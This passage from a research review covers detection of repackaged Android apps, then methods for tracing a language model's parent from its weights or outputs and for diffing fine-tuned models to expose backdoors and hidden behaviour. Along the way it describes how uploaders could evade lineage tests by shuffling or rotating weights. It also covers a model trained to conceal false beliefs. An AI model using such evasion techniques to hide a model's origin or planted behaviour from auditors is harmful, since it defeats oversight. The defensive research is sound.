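and ViewDroid uses a threshold of 0.7. For example, one repackager took a Sudoku game with seven screens and added five more, for advertisements and social features. If all seven original screens match, the score is 7/7, however much the copy adds. The formula works badly for very simple apps. A flashlight app had four screens, three of them from an advertising library, so it scored 0.75 against unrelated apps that used the same library.

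Zhang and colleagues tested ViewDroid on disguised apps by running 39 automatic obfuscators on 100 apps and comparing each result with the original. The average similarity stayed at 1.00 with 35 of the obfuscators and fell to between 0.92 and 0.97 with three others. It fell to zero with the last one, which encrypted the code so that the app decrypted it only while running. AndroGuard, an older tool that compares code, scored 0.03 on the encrypted apps and lower than ViewDroid on nearly all the others. The test did not include an attacker who knew how ViewDroid worked and inserted dummy screens to mislead it.

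ViewDroid found that 4.7% of 10,311 popular Google Play apps belonged to a repackaging pair. That figure includes both originals and copies. It also includes books and comics that publishers had turned into apps with the same conversion program. These apps share code but aren't necessarily stolen.

### Shared libraries and too many pairs

Advertising libraries caused 112 of ViewDroid's 129 false matches on Google Play before Zhang and colleagues excluded those libraries. Libraries can also hide a real match if a repackager replaces one large library with another. Detectors usually use a list of libraries to ignore, but no list is complete, and a detector that ignores a library will also miss malicious code hidden inside it. *Large-scale Third-party Library Detection* describes LibD, which recognises libraries by how the parts of an app's code depend on one another, even when a developer has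 renamed everything. Its makers tested it on 1,427,395 apps.

The number of comparisons is a bigger obstacle for large stores. A collection of $n$ apps contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so Google Play's 3 million apps form about 4.5 trillion pairs. *Rebooting Research on Detecting Repackaged Android Apps* (Li, Bissyandé and Klein, 2018) considers a hypothetical computer that runs 100 comparisons at a time, each taking a millisecond. Comparing every pair would take it about 520 days.

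A store that has already compared its existing apps only has to check new uploads. Zhou gives a rate of 1,000 a day for the official market in 2013, which would take the same computer a little over eight hours a day to check. But comparing two of ViewDroid's graphs takes about a second on average, a thousand times as long, so a store using ViewDroid would have to rule out most pairs in advance.

PiggyApp, a later system from Zhou's group, does this with some geometry. It separates the main part of an app, which does what the app advertises, from loosely connected parts such as advertising libraries or an attacker's additions. It then describes the main part by a set of features, including the Android functions it uses, and defines a distance $d$ between two such sets. For any apps $x$ and $y$ and a reference app $r$,

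$$
d(x,y) \ge |d(x,r) - d(y,r)|.
$$

If a new app is 0.9 from the reference app and a stored app is 0.2 from it, the new and stored apps must be at least 0.7 apart, so PiggyApp can skip comparing them. It processed 84,767 apps in under nine hours on one desktop computer.

PiggyApp found that between 0.97% and 2.7% of the apps in each market carried added code, with 1% in the official market. These shares are lower than DroidMOSS's at least partly because PiggyApp counts only copies with added code, which would exclude the Angry Birds copy. Repackagers had usually added advertising libraries, which appeared in thousands of apps, while dozens of apps had malicious additions.

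### MassVet examines what changed

Most repackaged apps contain no malware, so a store that finds a copy still has to decide whether the changes are harmful. *Finding Unknown Malice in 10 Seconds* (Chen et al., 2015) presents MassVet, which picks out suspicious changes without a prior description of the malware. Attackers tend to put the same malicious component into many different apps, so MassVet looks for components that are missing from other versions of the same app but appear in otherwise unrelated apps.

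When someone submits an app, MassVet removes known libraries and builds two kinds of graph. One shows how the app's screens connect, and the other shows the possible paths through each method, a named block of code. MassVet gives every node a position in space and reduces each graph to the weighted centre of its nodes. Similar graphs have centres close together, so MassVet can compare a few numbers instead of matching whole graphs. It keeps these numbers sorted and searches by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 30 steps for a billion entries.

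MassVet then looks for apps with similar screens but a different developer's signature. It treats these as relatives of the new app and examines only the methods that differ. It also looks for methods that the new app shares with apparently unrelated apps. If a puzzle game and a banking app from different developers share unusual code that isn't from a known library, MassVet treats that code as suspicious.

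Chen and colleagues ran MassVet on nearly 1.2 million apps from 33 markets. It checked each app within 10 seconds and identified more than 100,000 as malicious, including over 20 probably unknown to the security industry. It found more malware than any of the 54 scanners on VirusTotal, the file-scanning service.

MassVet has nothing to compare when an attacker adds a new malicious component to an app and the collection contains neither a related app nor another app with the same component. A store can search everything it hosts, but Li and colleagues point out that the original is often on another market, and nobody can easily collect the apps from all of them. Comparison also can't establish what the unusual code is for. An honest developer may add a feature that no related app has, so a store still needs some way to examine the code MassVet picks out.

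### Reading the app and running it

The detectors described so far mostly use static analysis, which inspects an app's files without running it. A store can do this on its own servers and block a bad app before anyone installs it. Dynamic analysis runs the app and records what it does, such as which servers it contacts. It can expose encrypted code, because the app has to decrypt that code before using it. But running every app takes far more computing, and Li and colleagues warn that malware can often detect a test environment and hide its behaviour. A test run may also never reach the harmful part of the app.

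*Resilient and Scalable Cloned App Detection using Forced Execution and Compression Trees* describes Dexsim, which forces an app to run branches it might otherwise skip and then compares the code that ran. On 28,000 cloned apps, it was at least 90% accurate and averaged 8 milliseconds per pair. That is fast for a dynamic method, but eight times as long as the comparison Li and colleagues imagined for Google Play.

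Other detectors look for traces of repackaging, so they don't need the original app. AndroidSOO checks the order in which the code file stores its text strings, which repackaging can change. Li and colleagues tried a similar approach with several clues, such as a mismatch between an app's package name and the name of the component that starts it. Their classifier had an F-measure of 81%, a score that combines the share of repackaged apps it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. Tools that compare pairs of apps often report much higher figures, but they can't flag a copy when the original is missing.

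### Results that others couldn't check

Li and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on repackaging published up to the end of 2017, 42 of which compared apps for similarity. Only seven of the 57 teams had released a working tool, and only four had published a set of apps labeled to show which were similar. The MassVet team had released neither. This made most of the results hard to replicate, though the review doesn't report any failed attempts. Just nine papers compared their scores with another method's.

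The review also concludes that most of the methods can't handle millions of apps. Its test is strict, and even a fast method fails if it needs the original app in its collection. PiggyApp fails for that reason, even though it solved much of the speed problem.

To give researchers a common test, Li and colleagues searched a collection of over 5 million apps for pairs with at least 80% of their code in common and different signing keys. They first grouped apps with similar features to skip unlikely pairs, but the comparisons still took about a month. The resulting dataset, RePack, contains 15,297 repackaged copies of 2,776 originals. One original had copies signed with 176 different keys. When the researchers installed and tried 100 of the pairs, they could clearly confirm 89 as repackaged.

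They then ran three of the seven public tools on RePack. The tools crashed on some pairs, leaving only 8,078 that all three could process. AndroGuard identified 86% of these as copies. FSquaDRA, which compares images and other resource files, identified only 11%, because repackagers often change those files too. SimiDroid, which compares code, missed only seven of the 11,255 pairs it could process.

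SimiDroid's near-perfect result on RePack is less impressive than it looks, because the dataset contains only pairs that a code comparison had already found. Any other tool that compares code should therefore do well on it, and copies with heavily disguised code are missing. RePack also has no pairs of unrelated apps, so it can't be used to measure how often a tool raises a false alarm.

### Protection and removal since 2018

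Some developers build defences into their own apps, commonly a check of the signing certificate that crashes the running app if someone else has signed it. Merlo and colleagues studied six such schemes in 2020 and showed how an attacker could get around them. They carried out a full attack on the only one whose code was public. The attacker has the whole app and can keep removing checks and testing the result until the copy works. Merlo and colleagues conclude that the attackers are winning, based on the number of working repackaged apps in circulation.

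Stores can also be slow to remove apps that detectors flag. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (2021) uses data from a phone security product that observed more than 8.8 million potentially harmful apps, not all of them repackaged, on 11.7 million devices in 2019 and 2020. After an app was identified as harmful, it stayed on Google Play for an average of 77 days and on third-party markets for 34. Android lets security products warn users about harmful apps but not delete them, and these apps stayed on phones for an average of 24 days after detection.

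## Can a model's parent be identified from its weights or answers?

A model's page on Hugging Face can name its base model, but the uploader decides whether to fill in that field and nobody checks it. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that more than 60% of the hub's models lacked information about their heritage. An auditor may therefore have to identify a suspect model's base model before comparing the two.

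Similarity hashes like those used to detect repackaged apps are little help in identifying a model's parent. Repackaging leaves long stretches of an app's code unchanged, whereas full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the file. Suppose each piece of a similarity hash covers 1,000 weights, and fine-tuning alters only one weight in 100, scattered at random. The probability that a piece stays unchanged is then $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000, so almost no pieces match. Full fine-tuning can alter nearly every weight, so even fewer pieces would match.

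The weights stay numerically close, though. Write the weights of two models with the same shape as two long lists, $u$ and $v$. Their cosine similarity is

$$
\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},
$$

which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, measured 0.9998 between Llama 2 7B and a fine-tune called Nous-Hermes. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two separately trained models end up far apart even if they behave alike. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and usually stays near them.

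Other measures of similarity are harder to interpret. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, based on how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer. Huawei denied copying the model. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before seeing the scores of unrelated pairs, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. A lineage test therefore needs to establish how similar unrelated models are.

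### Shuffled copies as a yardstick

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models were trained from independent random starting weights. Two models can therefore count as independent even if their developers used the same training data.

The test relies on a symmetry inside language models. Each layer contains a small network with thousands of hidden units. Each unit receives its input through one row of a weight matrix and sends its output through one column of another. Swapping two units, along with their rows and columns, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Because the starting weights are random and training treats all units alike, training was just as likely to produce the units in any other order. Shuffling them therefore produces an exchangeable copy of the model without training another one.

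To test a suspect against a candidate parent, Zhu and colleagues measure their similarity $s$. They then shuffle the candidate's units at random 99 times and compare each copy with the suspect. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, is

$$
p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least } s}{99 + 1}.
$$

If the models are independent, the unshuffled candidate is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A derivative inherits the order of its parent's units, so the unshuffled candidate ranks above all 99 shuffled copies. The p-value is then 1/100, the smallest that 99 copies allow.

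A p-value of 0.01 isn't small enough for a hub. If a checker compared an unrelated upload with 37 base models and accepted any match at 0.01, the chance of at least one false match would be about 31%, assuming the comparisons were independent. A faster version of the test gives much smaller p-values. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, checks whether the pairs occupy the same positions, and combines the results from all the layers.

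Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the derivatives, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of what Meta used for Llama 2. Comparing the models' output probabilities worked less well. Code Llama's outputs differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' outputs did.

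The faster test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B. The p-value was below $10^{-307}$, about the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. The same comparison with Llama 2 gave 0.57 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.54 for Palmyra-Fin, two other models of the same size. Miqu and Llama 2 are therefore related, but the test can't show which is the parent or whether both descend from a third model.

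### Disguises that don't change the answers

An uploader can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. The derivative gives exactly the same answers as before, but its units are no longer in the same order as the parent's.

Zhu and colleagues designed another test for this case. In most current language models, each hidden unit has a row in two matrices, called "gate" and "up", and the layer multiplies the two results. Shuffling the units breaks the model unless each unit's two rows move together. The test runs text through both models and pairs their units twice, once by the gate results and once by the up results. Both pairings recover the same shuffle if the models are related, but would agree only by chance if the models are independent.

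This agreement test has no proven error rate, but its scores on 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. Every related pair scored almost zero. The researchers also replaced the small network in one layer of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, with a network twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate it. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers, one at a time but never all at once, and the test recognised the replacement every time.

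Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, instead compare a quantity that shuffling can't affect. Let $W_{\text{in}}$ be the matrix leading into a layer's hidden units and $W_{\text{out}}$ the matrix leading out, and let $M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$. If $P$ is a shuffle, then

$$
(W_{\text{out}} P^{\top})(P W_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}} = M,
$$

because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix $I$. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves $M$ unchanged.

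Unrelated trained models still have something in common in $M$, a component along the diagonal that training tends to produce. Thakur and Khoury remove it by subtracting the average diagonal entry:

$$
R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d} I,
$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal and $d$ is the width of the matrix. What remains is the centred residual signature of that layer. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the signatures of matching layers. Two models count as related if they score higher than the reference model does against any independently trained model.

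The score had an AUC of 1.0 on 52 pairs of small networks and on 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters. The derivatives included fine-tuned, pruned and quantised models, and models with a LoRA added to their weights. The AUC stayed at 1.0 after shuffling and after rescaling, though the researchers tried rescaling only on the small networks. They then shuffled the units of public derivatives from four families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal, while the new score didn't change.

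They also compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models of the same shape. Meta's chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna 0.996. Code Llama scored only 0.336 because Meta had trained it much further, but the seven unrelated models all scored 0.0004 or less. The gap is wide, but seven unrelated models are few for setting a threshold. By the same ranking argument as before, they can't support a p-value below 1/8. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories (2026)* also found that heavy fine-tuning weakens two older weight-based fingerprints, while its own fingerprint's score stayed close to 1 on every fine-tuned model tested.

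An uploader who knows about the centred signature can train the model to lower its score. In a test on small networks, lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model raised the network's error by 1.5%, and pushing it reliably lower raised the error by 12%. An uploader might accept a 1.5% increase, but Thakur and Khoury did not try the attack on language models.

An uploader could also disguise a model by rotation. A language model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and the uploader could express that list in rotated coordinates and adjust every matrix to compensate. The signatures would then no longer match. Thakur and Khoury argue that rotation would also change the answers of models such as Llama and Mistral, which multiply each number in the list by a learned scale. But the uploader could keep the answers unchanged by first multiplying those scales into the neighbouring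 matrices and setting them to 1. The agreement test should still work, since the hidden units' results on a given text stay the same.

Changing the architecture stops many tests from running. Thakur and Khoury's method requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width. According to *FNF (2026)*, most fingerprints can't handle a change like the one that produced SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers expanded Mistral 7B from 32 layers to 48. The agreement test, however, can compare layers one pair at a time. Zhu and colleagues used it to find which layers Meta had kept when it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B.

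### A test that uses only answers

Shuffling or rotating a model's weights does not affect a test that uses only the model's output. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the suspect and a candidate parent the same random short prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because almost any two models would agree on them. Unrelated models also agree by chance, so the researchers also count the suspect's matches with a set of control models that are not its ancestors.

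Suppose the suspect matches the candidate on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 560. The two rates average 0.59, and a standard test for comparing proportions gives

$$
z = \frac{0.620 - 0.560}{\sqrt{0.59 \times 0.41 \times \frac{2}{1000}}} \approx 2.73 .
$$

If the suspect really agreed equally often with both models, the candidate would lead by this much only about 0.3% of the time ($p = 0.0032$).

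The candidate has to beat every control, and the test adjusts for the number of comparisons. It sorts the p-values and requires the smallest of $m$ to be at most $0.05/m$, the next at most $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. With ten controls that all match 560 times, every p-value is 0.0032. The strictest limit is 0.005, so the test identifies the candidate as the parent. With 20 such controls, the strictest limit would be 0.0025, and the test would not identify a parent. A single control with 590 matches would also prevent identification, since that comparison gives a p-value of 0.085.

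Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 models from Hugging Face, none larger than 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents they named were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. With more prompts, they found more relationships but also more false ones, because the test began to flag unrelated models that behaved alike. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, the share of correct verdicts fell to 55% in a benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied one.

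*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on 176 other models. The test found 146 of 160 true relationships and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. These figures all come from models whose uploaders weren't trying to hide anything. Someone who knew about the test could fine-tune a model to choose different words, and Nikolić and colleagues leave that case to future work.

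### Scanning a hub

Bin Adil and Aamir have built a public scanner that compares a model's weights with those of 37 base models. It samples the same positions in every model, so it reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of the roughly 15 gigabytes in a 7-billion-parameter model. A scan takes about two minutes and needs no graphics card. At that speed, a thousand computers could scan 3.27 million repositories in under five days.

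The scanner combines four kinds of evidence, including cosine similarity, into a probability. It identifies a parent at 0.9 or above and reports an unresolved relationship between 0.5 and 0.9. On a benchmark of real models, it identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives it was scored on and made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence.

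The scanner also reads GGUF files. The usual conversion to GGUF reorders some rows of a Llama model's weights, so the scanner has to restore their order before comparing them. At 4 bits or fewer, rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. The scanner still finds the right parent but can't detect whether someone fine-tuned the model before quantising it. An uploader could therefore pass off a lightly fine-tuned model as a plain quantised copy.

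Shuffling or rotating the weights defeats three of the scanner's four kinds of evidence. The fourth uses singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions and don't depend on the order of its rows. If only the singular values match, the scanner reports that the model may have been disguised. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that the scanner can resist a determined attacker, and they cite work by Nasery and colleagues (2025) that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust.

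### Which model came first

Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a parent from its child. Horwitz and colleagues were the first to rebuild whole family trees from weights alone. Their method, MoTHer, links models whose weights are close together. To find the direction of each link, it uses kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are among the weights. Extreme values usually become more common during the original training and rarer during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model should have fewer of them than its parent. MoTHer then finds the tree that best fits both kinds of evidence.

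MoTHer placed between 83% and 100% of models correctly in four collections of 105 image models each. It did much worse when Li and colleagues tested it on 16 families of language models in *Witness Overlap*, identifying the original model in three.

One method uses a third model from the same family to tell which of two models is the parent. Suppose two people fine-tune the same parent for different purposes. The children's weights usually differ from the parent's in unrelated directions, so the angle between the two differences is about 90 degrees and the cosine is near zero. Measured from one child instead, the differences to the parent and to the other child point partly in the same direction. If both children are equally far from the parent, that angle is 45 degrees and the cosine is 0.71. In real language models, the average cosine was 0.02 measured from the parent and 0.55 measured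 from the child.

Given a parent and its child, the method picks the model with the lower cosine as the parent. It was right 95.3% of the time with one witness and 99.4% with all available witnesses. A variant that compares only the main directions of change found the original model in all 16 families. The correct answers came from model pages on Hugging Face, so mistakes there would affect the scores. The method was less reliable at telling a parent and child from two siblings, averaging 82.4% accuracy across the two classes. Li and colleagues didn't test it against deliberate tampering. Shuffling a model's units would probably defeat the method, because it subtracts weights position by position.

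*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs lineage trees without access to model weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and later descendants inherit some of that increase. The method identified 74% of parents when it had the training examples, compared with about 17% by chance in a tree of seven models. It needs a list of every task used for fine-tuning, which an auditor of anonymous uploads seldom has.

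### Models with several parents

A family tree gives each model only one parent, so it can't represent a merge. Ogawa and colleagues exclude merges, and Horwitz and colleagues report only a preliminary experiment on them. The witness method can detect that a merge descends from its family's original model, with about 96% to 97% accuracy from one witness, but it doesn't identify the models that were merged.

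Thakur and Khoury mixed a reference network with an unrelated one in different proportions. Their score rose steadily with the reference network's share, so a middling score can indicate a merge. It can also indicate heavy fine-tuning, as with Code Llama.

Bin Adil and Aamir can recover the proportions in which a merged model's parents were combined if the auditor supplies a list of possible parents. Most merging methods roughly compute a weighted average, so their scanner looks for the shares, adding up to 1, that best reproduce the merged model's weights. For Monarch-7B, whose maker published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it found 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The result depends on the list. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out another model's true parent, the scanner assigned a share of 0.44 to one of that model's grandparents.

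### Fingerprints planted by the publisher

A publisher can also prepare for lineage checks before releasing a model by training it to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. If a derivative gives the same reply, it probably came from that model. This is technically a harmless backdoor, with the secret prompt as its trigger, so a backdoor scanner might flag it.

Researchers disagree about how well these fingerprints last. In tests by *KinGuard (2026)*, fine-tuning completely erased a scheme called Chain&Hash and made another, instructional fingerprinting (IF), unreliable. Merging quickly erased both. But *DNF (2026)* found that IF still worked every time after two rounds of fine-tuning and survived merging much better. The amount of training may explain the difference. *DNF* used 5,000 examples in each round, while *KinGuard* used up to 52,000 and trained on them twice. The two also merged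 different models.

*KinGuard* plants knowledge instead of a fixed phrase, and its fingerprint worked almost every time after merging. *Prompt2Fingerprint (2026)* reports that its fingerprints survived quantisation and, in most models, further fine-tuning. These methods can't identify derivatives of base models that were already released without a fingerprint. A missing fingerprint is also weak evidence that a model has a different parent, since the uploader may have removed it.

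### What a defender can do with the result

Someone who plants a backdoor in a popular model usually wants to benefit from its name and has little reason to hide the parent. A false claim of origin is more useful, and lineage tests are good at exposing those. If a page describes a model as a quantised copy of Qwen but the weights match a different base model, the description is wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner warns about such contradictions when the evidence is strong, and it doesn't treat an empty field as a false claim. They also cite Reflection-70B, which its makers promoted as a breakthrough fine-tune in September 2024 until users compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up.

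An auditor who identifies the parent also knows which base model to subtract from the suspect. If the auditor picks the wrong version, the weight difference will include everything the publisher changed between versions, which could hide a small planted change. Closely related versions can be hard to tell apart. For example, a fine-tune of Mistral 7B may match versions 0.1 and 0.3 so closely that the scanner reports a tie. Ogawa and colleagues note that a backdoor detector by Zhong and Raghunathan (2026) relies on the base model's weights and performs worse without them. If an uploader has shuffled the hidden units, the pairings from the agreement test could also help the auditor put them back in order before subtracting.

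Lineage tests can't determine whether a change is malicious. Suppose two people fine-tune the same base model with the same settings, and one of them adds a few hundred poisoned examples. Both derivatives will probably be almost equally similar to the base model, and a lineage test will correctly identify the same parent for both.

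## What does a comparison with the base model reveal?

An auditor who has identified a suspect model's base can examine what the fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this model diffing, and it requires neither the trigger nor the training data. MassVet used a similar method for app stores, examining only the code that differed between related apps. Changes to a model are harder for an expert to interpret than a few changed lines of code, because they may involve billions of unlabelled numbers.

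An auditor can compare the two models' weights, outputs, or activations (the numbers a model computes on the way from input to output).

### The strongest directions in the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for the main pattern in each matrix's weight difference. A matrix $W$ that receives a list of numbers $a$ outputs $Wa$. For the same input, the fine-tuned matrix $W'$ adds something to that output:

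$$
W'a - Wa = \Delta W a .
$$

Here is an example with two-by-two matrices:

$$
W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 \\ -0.5 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.7 & 1.0 \\ 1.0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.8 \\ 1.5 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

A singular value decomposition splits $\Delta W$ into simple parts, with the strongest first:

$$
\Delta W = 2.4 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1 \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.
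$$

Each part consists of a strength, an output direction (the column) and an input pattern (the row). The input (0.8, 0.6) matches the first pattern, so fine-tuning adds (1.44, 1.92) to the matrix's output. The input (−0.6, 0.8) matches only the second, so fine-tuning adds (−0.08, 0.06). Although all four weights changed, fine-tuning essentially just pushes the output towards (0.6, 0.8) when the input resembles (0.8, 0.6).

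A matrix in a real model has thousands of such parts. In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan take the two matrices that write into the list of numbers passed from layer to layer, and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each. They expect a planted behaviour to appear there because each training example changes a matrix by an input pattern multiplied by a correction. If many examples share a trigger and a reply, their changes are alike and add up to one strong part.

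Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor a deployed model. They record how closely the activations line up with each direction on ordinary prompts, then flag any later prompt that falls outside the recorded range. After $n - 1$ clean prompts, the next clean prompt has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 prompts.

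The measured rate was below 1% of prompts (below 1.2% in an earlier workshop version of *Watch the Weights*). In eight of nine types of backdoored model, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the answers to triggered prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the ordinary prompts already contained some of the trigger words, such as "2024". On five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning, it caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A simpler check, which measured how far each prompt's activations were from the base model's, caught between 11.5% and 97.4%.

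A monitor only reacts when a triggered prompt arrives. To audit models in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that aligned most strongly with each direction. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, while Llama 3.1 8B had two and OLMo 7B had one. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. So the directions reflect real changes in behaviour, at least in this case. But the audit can't reveal a backdoor unless some of the conversations contain the trigger.

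When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the suspect model's own weights instead of from the difference between its weights and the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

### Turning a direction into words

An auditor can also translate a direction into words without running any conversations. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token, to give every possible next token a score called a logit. The logit lens applies this step to a direction from an earlier layer and sorts the tokens by score.

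This shortcut assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. Later layers may rotate or stretch it, though. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this. Its makers measured how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ alters the final activations, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. The result is one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer. For activations $h$, the lens gives

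$$
\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h)\bigr),
$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

In a toy model with three tokens, take the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the example above and ignore the rescaling. Suppose the later layers rotate this direction by 90 degrees to (−0.8, 0.6).

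| Token | Its row in $W_U$ | Logit lens score | Jacobian lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| whale | (0.5, 0.9) | 1.02 | 0.14 |
| the | (0.9, −0.2) | 0.38 | −0.84 |
| tax | (−0.7, 0.3) | −0.18 | 0.74 |

The logit lens puts "whale" first, but the direction would actually make the model more likely to write "tax".

The Jacobian lens only works with single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several. Gurnee and colleagues found its word lists mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the lists in the last layers converge on the model's next output and again reveal little. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the older logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, though GPT-2 is a small and old model.

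A later version, the J++-lens, sorts activations into eight groups, averages the effects within each, and gives little or negative weight to groups that produce incoherent lists. It also calculates the effects differently, which *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* found makes the early layers easier to interpret. Making a lens takes a lot of computing, but one lens works for every derivative of the same base model. Hugging Face's *Jacobian Lens* page offers ready-made lenses for some models.

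### Activations on ordinary text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare what the two models compute when they process the same text. They take 10,000 random web texts and record the activations at each of the first five tokens in the middle layer. For each position, they average the difference between the suspect's activations $h^S$ and the base model's $h^B$:

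$$
\delta = \text{average of } (h^S - h^B) .
$$

The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between the two models' activations on texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. This average difference often reveals what the fine-tuning was about. The researchers turned it into a list of words using both the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a short prompt and records what the model would write next. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the list included "Culinary" and "masterful". The researchers also added the difference to the suspect model's activations while it was writing. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model wrote about a baking method instead.

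Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts or bad advice, others had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had learned to express a love of cats. None had a backdoor with a trigger. GPT-5 received the word lists and sample answers, could send five prompts to each pair of models, and identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the word lists, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the lists and 1% without them.

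The method worked about as well when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the version from before chat training. So an auditor who subtracts an earlier version of the base model might still detect a narrow fine-tune.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can predict them better by favoring cakes whatever the text. When they removed the trace from three models, all three got worse at predicting their own training data. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace was overfitting.

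As expected, more varied training data weakened the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced it considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer identify even the general subject on average. The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

### Words that became more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the models' outputs. For a text $x$ and a possible next token $v$, they subtract the base model's logit from the suspect's:

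$$
\Delta^v(x) = \ell_S^v(x) - \ell_B^v(x) .
$$

They do this at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary texts, and note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each of the 30,000 positions. A token's score is the number of positions at which it was among those 100. A token can get the top score without ever appearing in an answer, because a rise in its logit counts even if the token remains very unlikely.

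The method doesn't need the weights or activations, but the two models must share a vocabulary. It takes little compute, since each model processes only 30,000 tokens. Kocher and colleagues compared it with the Activation Difference Lens on models whose training data included up to two ordinary texts for every fine-tuning example. The method found more relevant words than the lens at every mixture, and an AI agent using those words described the fine-tuning better.

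Another test of Diff Mining used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. (Reward models score a language model's answers during training.) Diff Mining listed words related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. With Spanish text, the method also listed names of colours, which matched a belief it had missed with English text.

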